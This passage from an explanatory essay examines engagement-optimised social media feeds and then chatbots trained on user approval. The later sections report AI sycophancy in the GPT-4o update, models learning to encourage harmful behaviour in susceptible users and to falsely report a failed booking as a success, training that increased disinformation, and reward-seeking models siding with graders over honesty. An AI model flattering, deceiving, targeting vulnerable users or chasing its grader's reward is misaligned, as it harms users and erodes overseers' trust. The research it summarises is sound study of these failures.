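Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes, including weakening a part of the formula that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for posts about health and civic issues. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other topics. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August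 2021 the company said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

The best-known weight is the one Facebook gave to anger. From 2017, an emoji reaction, including an angry face, counted five times as much as a like, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) in the Washington Post. The Cato Institute replied that every emoji had the same weight and that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love promoted far more posts. This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but a post that mainly made people angry still got the extra points. Facebook eventually cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. The Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were no less active.

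Facebook disputed the conclusions that journalists drew from the documents. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation and that a company team was working to limit the damage. A spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In statements quoted by Fortune (2021), the company said that a selection from millions of documents could not support fair conclusions, and that profiting by harming users' well-being would not be in its commercial interest.

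Given Zuckerberg's public aim, MSI had a proxy error because it counted quarrels as meaningful interactions. The weight on anger looks like an error of this kind, since correcting it did not reduce user activity. The reshare problem was instead a conflict of interest. Zuckerberg was unwilling to let the metric fall much in exchange for less false and divisive content, which suggests that he wanted the interactions for their own sake or for the business.

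### Time targets and a study Meta stopped

Zuckerberg has denied before Congress that Facebook aimed to increase the time people spend on their feeds. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin contrast this denial with the company's financial reports, in which it warns investors that lower engagement could seriously harm revenue. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer confronted Zuckerberg with emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had set goals of raising time spent by double-digit percentages. He replied that the company, now called Meta, used to have such goals but had since changed its approach.

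Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, an unpublished 2020 study in which Meta researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to measure how giving up Facebook affected people. According to Meta documents quoted in the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that negative media coverage of the company had tainted the results. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs have quoted its documents selectively.

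Meta's objection has some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But published studies of the same kind share this weakness. Meta could have released the result with a warning or designed a better study.

### The case for engagement

The simplest argument for maximising engagement is that it relies on users' choices. Nobody has to open the app, and a person who dislikes a post can scroll past it. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from people's behaviour, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Stated preferences can be a poor guide to behaviour, since many people who say they want more serious news don't read it when they get it. Cameron and colleagues quote a Facebook employee who wrote in 2018 that the evidence in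 favour of ranking was "extensive, and nearly universal". People liked ranked feeds more than chronological ones, and usage dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off.

Engagement is also easy to measure. A platform learns something about a particular person and a particular post from every tap and pause, whereas few users answer surveys, and nobody could rate everything they see.

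Other industries provide evidence that personalised ranking helps customers. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly and colleagues studied a large online retailer that randomly showed some shoppers personalised rankings and others a list of bestsellers. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings searched and bought more. Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, even though the algorithm gave some weight to profit. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) point out in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that the gains were uneven. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) attributes most of the extra viewing from Netflix's recommendations to matching people with suitable titles rather than to putting titles in front of them. Moderately popular titles gained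 most.

The retail result is stronger evidence of welfare than the Netflix result, because shoppers had to decide whether something was worth their money. The Netflix study measures viewing, so it can't show whether people were later glad they had watched. A social media feed is closer to Netflix than to a shop, since looking at another post takes time but no money.

Any other objective also requires someone to decide what is good for users. Republican officials met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about the new algorithm. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. A company that ranks by engagement can at least answer such complaints by saying that it treats everyone's clicks alike.

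Ranking by engagement may do less political harm than its critics fear. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political posts. Up to three months later, the researchers detected no effect on the users' political attitudes or on polarisation.

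### Why use can be a poor guide to what people want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how engagement can mislead a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness. They give the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl while hoping that the host won't refill it. In their model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts to the current post and a reflective self that thinks ahead. They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

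The basic model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop.

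A user sees 1/(1 − q) posts on average before having had enough, and then another p/(1 − p) out of impulse. The average length of a visit and its net value to the user are therefore

posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, four versions of a feed give these results:

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
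| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more compulsive still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 10.7, if the user opens the app | −0.7 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen a visit from six posts to nine. A platform that measures only engagement can't tell them apart, although one is seven times as valuable to the user as the other. In the last row, a user who can foresee how the visit will go never opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts, and why a series of changes that each increase engagement can end with people leaving.

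The platform in the model has good intentions, so its mistake is a proxy error. A platform that sells advertising by the post earns the same from the second feed as from the third, and has little reason to find out which one it has built unless users start to leave. The model does not show that real feeds are like crisps, and some may be more like salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

A feed's algorithm has to infer the state of mind behind a person's behaviour, which Kleinberg and others call the inversion problem. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, cites their work and argues that three mechanisms make the problem worse. First, quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a model trained on behaviour learns mostly about the reactions. Second, the feed influences what people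 do next, and their behaviour becomes new training data. Third, across millions of users, these loops can produce effects that nobody would predict from one person's feed, such as hostility between political groups.

As evidence for the second mechanism, the feedback loop, Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists ranked by earlier downloads. Small early leads grew until a few songs dominated, and different songs won when the researchers repeated the experiment with new groups. A song's quality, measured by its popularity when people could not see earlier downloads, was a poor predictor of its success. The experiment supports the feedback loop, but Lerman's full account, which links reactive clicks to national polarisation and eating disorders, is a hypothesis that connects many separate findings.

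People may also use a product they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments in which US college students could win real payments for giving up their accounts for four weeks. The average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at the university, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Much of what looked like enjoyment was therefore a wish to avoid being left out. This problem does not depend on impulsiveness, since a student who thought the choice through would also stay while their friends did. The participants were all students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do.

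### Asking users about the posts they see

Milli and colleagues compared revealed and stated preferences on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, without knowing which feed it came from. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

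| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

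Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, which supports the case for maximising engagement. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. Users' choice of accounts to follow does not explain this difference, because both feeds reflect that choice.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This third feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so a feed that gives people what they ask for could become an echo chamber. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and civil tweets from opponents may have been rare among them. When they broke ties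 in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more of their own side.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked at values instead of individual posts. In September and October 2024 they asked 715 US users of X how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as tolerance, achievement and pleasure, and compared the answers with the values expressed in each person's feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values. The algorithm tended to promote posts that did not. The correlation between users' values and the promoted values was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, so the values promoted to Republicans were almost unrelated to their own.

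Replies may explain the pattern. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed. This fits the ranking code Twitter published in 2023, which weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, and X may simply have had more right-wing posts for Democrats to object to.

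X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely accepted the diagnosis. He said the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the biggest cause of "ragebait". The company had recently increased that prediction's weight 15-fold for friends' posts, and he said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, though he gave no data.

### Why experiments on Meta and X seem to disagree

The Meta experiment of 2020 found no political effect from switching ranking off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found an effect on X, but only from switching ranking on. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned US users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, which is the default, and the rest the chronological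 one, so the experiment tested both switching ranking on and switching it off.

| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on (percentage points) | Effect of switching ranking off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
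| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant and none in the second are. The group that switched ranking off was about three times as large as the other, so a small sample does not explain its lack of significant effects. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation).

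Switching ranking off had no measurable effect on political attitudes on either company's platforms, and neither experiment found an effect on polarisation. The Meta experiment did not test the effect of switching ranking on for people who had been without it.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it helped them find. X's algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal ones 3% more likely, and showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it.

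Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than those on the default. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but these users may also differ in unmeasured ways. X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 had different owners and content. The Meta study looked mainly at deep-seated attitudes, which may change less easily than opinions about the news. Both experiments changed the feeds of only a few users, so they could not show how politicians and publishers adapt to an algorithm, as the Polish party did.

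The shift on X could have happened without anyone intending it, because an algorithm that rewards replies and reposts will favour whichever side's activists provoke more of them. Whether a shift towards conservative views is harmful depends on one's politics, but people of any party might object to a change in public opinion that is a by-product of how an algorithm weights engagement.

### Teenagers' mental health

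Harm to teenagers' mental health worries parents and courts most, and it is also the hardest harm to tie to a feed's objective. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that most studies have found small, mixed or no effects, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more. A US National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

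Most of the studies are surveys that compare heavy and light users. Lerman cites meta-analyses that consistently find worse mental health among heavier users, but acknowledges that researchers still debate the cause. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that this figure combines social media with television and girls with boys, and found a stronger link for girls' use of social media. But even a strong correlation would not show whether heavy use came before poor mental health or after it.

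Natural experiments are better evidence of cause. Facebook opened to US colleges one after another from 2004, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) could compare students who had access with students who did not yet. Access worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The students were slightly older than the teenagers in the debate, and Facebook did not yet have its News Feed when it opened to them, so ranking for engagement can't have caused most of this harm. The researchers thought the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

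The results of deactivation experiments are consistent with Project Mercury's. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election, in a study with about 35,000 participants. Emotional state improved by an average of 0.06 standard deviations among people who stopped using Facebook and 0.04 among those who stopped using Instagram. These average effects on adults are small, but the effect could still have been large for a few people.

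Meta's internal research on teenagers relied on asking them what they thought. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that, for 11 of the 12 problems it asked about, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Neither figure is good evidence of Instagram's effect, because people often can't tell what is making them feel better or worse.

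Deactivating an account removes the whole product, including messages from friends and late-night scrolling, so deactivation studies can't isolate the effect of ranking. The feed experiments do isolate it. Those that measured well-being, including the one by Gauthier and colleagues, found no significant change, but their participants were adults. It is plausible that maximising engagement harms teenagers, particularly those who linger on posts about dieting and get more of them, but the evidence is still mostly indirect. A company could also change its feed's objective without removing the other causes of harm.

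### Alternatives to engagement

The smallest change is to keep the formula and add a prediction of what people would say in a survey. Suppose the platform in the first example asks some users whether posts were worth their time, and trains a model to predict the answers. The model predicts a 60% chance of a "yes" for the holiday photo, 20% for the political article and 70% for the guide. If a "yes" has a weight of 3, the scores become 2.65, 2.15 and 2.55. The political article falls from first place to last, even though a comment still adds 30 points.

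Survey answers are also an imperfect proxy for what people want, because people may give the answers they think they should. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid this by asking 20 young adults to build a news feed for an invented person. The participants' feeds used more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed did, and the participants rated their own feeds as more satisfying. They also kept some entertaining posts suited to the person. The researchers chose only people whose behaviour differed from what they said they wanted, so the study cannot show how common that gap is.

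Another approach ranks posts by values instead of predicted actions. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) had a language model score posts on the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used. Users set the weight of each value, for example choosing more caring and less dominance. But many people find it hard to describe what they want, so in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that interviews users about the purpose of their feed and asks about cases they had not considered, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed.

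These methods all serve the individual user, so they could strengthen echo chambers. Ranking for agreement across groups, often called bridging, favours posts that people on both sides value. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested bridging and related ideas in the largest of these experiments. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Users kept the platform's ranking or got one of five alternatives, which variously promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, or added reliable news or posts that challenge political stereotypes.

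| Approach | Test | Main result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by users' ratings (Milli and colleagues) | 806 users, about 20 tweets each | Less anger and hostility than in the engagement feed | Fewer posts from political opponents |
| Ranking by chosen values (Jahanbakhsh and colleagues) | Two experiments with 141 and 250 users | Users could tell the new feed from the engagement feed, and the two orders were almost unrelated (correlation 0.06) | Harder to recognise when users set several values at once |
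| Interviews (Popowski and colleagues) | 400 users on Bluesky | 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the other and 23% had no preference | Compared with a feed the users had described themselves, not with an engagement feed |
| Bridging and related methods (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 users on three platforms | Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations | Slightly worse reported experiences, no effect on well-being or news knowledge |

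Only the last test followed people through months of ordinary use. The first used feeds that nobody scrolled through. The second showed that a feed can reflect someone's chosen values, but not that the person would be happier with it after a month.

The bridging experiment reduced polarisation only slightly. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, which moved hostile political posts down the feed, produced a similar change of 2.1 points. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, so the effect might be larger if a platform made the change for everyone.

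One of the five alternatives, promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones, reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant harm to users' experience. Adding news reduced it by about as much, but users reported worse experiences. The purest form of bridging, which replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, had no significant effect on polarisation by itself.

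The alternative rankings also changed active time only slightly, and the direction of the change depended on the platform. On average, they reduced it by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking was apparently not the best one for keeping people on X. A company that rejects any change that lowers engagement might therefore adopt these rankings on X and refuse them on Facebook, although they were meant to serve the same public purpose on both.

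## Training chatbots on user approval

A social media feed picks from posts that people have already written, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so a company that trains a chatbot on users' reactions changes the content of those answers.

### From ratings to a training signal

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers have to train it to give good answers, but nobody can define a good answer in a formula. Instead, developers usually train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then use its scores as the objective for reinforcement learning (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026, *Who's in Charge?*).

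In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a number r. The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training minimises the log loss on the raters' choices. If 73% of raters prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is about 1, whether they preferred A for its accuracy or for its flattery.

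A company's commercial interests can affect which raters it chooses, how it combines the reward model with other signals, and which version of the chatbot it launches.

Companies have usually paid annotators to rate answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why companies are also interested in customers' own reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. These reactions cost nothing, help to personalise the product, and may lead people to use it more. But users often rate advice about their own plans and quarrels, so they have more reason than annotators to reward agreement.

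What a chatbot learns also depends on how its reward signals are combined. Suppose someone asks whether to spend their savings on opening a café. A candid answer sets out the risks, and a flattering one praises the idea. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
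|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry more than a third of the weight in training, the training favours flattering answers, even though nobody at the company has decided to reward flattery.

Companies often run an A/B test before launching a new version of a chatbot, giving some users the new version while others keep the old one. If a company then chooses the version people like or use more, it is selecting for approval and use, even if neither was part of the training objective.

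### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, adjustments to the chatbot's memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

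The new version generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. But sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company had to choose between the experts' impressions and the users' positive reactions, and it launched the update.

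OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

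OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to its expert testers, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and fuller notes on each update. The company had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch flattery only if people eventually tire of it.

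### How much commercial pressure contributed

OpenAI's account lists usage patterns among its A/B test measures, but does not report the usage results in this case. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Engineers built many candidate versions and tested the best few on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI released HH anyway, and staff later concluded that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

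The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted by the blogger ziyunli, that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because the model was popular.

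Much of the failure was proxy error. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already included the line "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune reported. A good test for flattery might well have stopped the update. But the launch decision also suggests commercial pressure, because staff had received a warning and put more trust in figures that track business growth. The quick reversal is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would sacrifice growth for its users' sake, since many users were complaining and keeping the update might have driven some away.

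The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, according to chief executive Sam Altman, but going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. In August 2025 the company introduced GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman called for "better use of user signals". OpenAI had accepted a less engaging product for safety, but it then tried to win the engagement back. This looks like a conflict of interest, though the company did not always settle it in favour of growth.

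### How flattering advice affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy has effects beyond annoying people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 leading models requests for advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. Its members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

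The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. On seven-point scales, those who got the sycophantic chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right afterwards and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, thought its answers were better, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

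Nobody could check who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some of the endorsements may have been deserved. The other two experiments used dilemmas based on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the effects on participants' judgement were larger. A bigger limitation is that none of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic rather than from flattery making them less so. The experiments also measured people's intentions after a single exchange, not what they did later.

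Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used an AI model to search more than 500,000 rated conversations for signs that the user might come away with false beliefs, or was leaving moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Conversations where these signs were moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

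Users gave lower ratings when they regretted the result, for example after sending a partner a message that Claude had written. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief got above-average ratings, probably because the users did not realise it was false. Training on thumbs ratings can therefore reward a model for harm that users don't notice, even if it also teaches the model to avoid more obvious harm. Severe cases were rare, and serious distortion of reality was possible in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the AI classifier made mistakes.

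### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot directly on such ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it to produce more answers like those with good ratings. They chose four settings where they expected problems.

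| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good in the short term | Leave out the drawbacks |
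| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

At first, all the simulated users rewarded the harmful behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of them did, and gave each user a short background that hinted at their character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

If the model could not tell users apart, encouraging drug use would please two users in 100 and displease the other 98, so training would discourage it. Once the model can tell them apart, it can give each group the answers that group rates highly, so the small number of susceptible users does little to prevent the harm. An average over all users, such as the result of an A/B test, would barely show it.

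The remedies only partly worked. Adding standard safety examples had little effect, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it replaced false claims of success with subtler attempts to discourage people from taking their trips. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

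The simulated users are the study's main weakness, because the researchers decided in advance what these users would reward. But the targeting result requires only that a few real people rate harmful answers highly and give some clue to who they are. The Claude ratings make it plausible that some people would rate harmful answers highly, and chatbots that remember earlier conversations have many clues to who those people are.

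### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Businesses and politicians can also train chatbots to win over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between pairs of messages. The models learned from the winning messages and, in one version of the training, also from the readers' comments. A separate model then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives results for training with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model minus 50%, in percentage points.

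| Task and model | Gain | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
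| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became less truthful in five of these six cases, despite instructions to stick to the facts. El and Zou stress relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which sounds more dramatic than the absolute rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

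Dishonesty and success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but sold hardly any better, while Llama's posts attracted more readers and contained less disinformation. The gains may carry over to real audiences, at least for sales. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, the participants chose the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

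### Models that aim to please the grader

Developers also train models with automated graders, such as tests that check whether a program works. A model may score well because it does what its developers want, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. Researchers call the second case reward-seeking. The two cases look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

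In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task where they had to choose between finishing the job and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

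| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two columns, the influence of the grader relative to the leadership is

Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

A positive Δ means the model tends to side with the grader. Δ rises from about 0.7 early in training to 4.2 later.

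The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, as training continued, the versions sided more often with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader rather than to instructions in general.

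The trend varied between tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the mostly coding-related situations they tested. The versions were never released, and safety training might have changed the result. The graders were also automated, so the study does not show that a model trained on thumbs-up clicks will seek users' approval in the same deliberate way. But the study does raise a problem for the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised, because a reward-seeking model could give candid answers in a test where it expects candour to be rewarded, and flatter people elsewhere.

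### Leaderboards based on votes

Users' approval also affects training through public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores using the same kind of formula as a reward model. A high position brings publicity, so companies have a reason to train their models to rank well.

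*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good versions had scores with a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

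Companies can also learn from the contests their models enter. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena data. In an experiment, raising the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a separate test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The test's questions resemble the Arena's, so the gain may partly reflect a better fit to Arena voters' tastes. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

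In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operator, LMArena, disputed a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the share of open models at 40.9%. This disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from those whose developers publish only the trained model, and they estimate that the two groups together received 38.6% of the data. LMArena also said that the paper's figure for how much private testing can raise a score did not come from Arena data.

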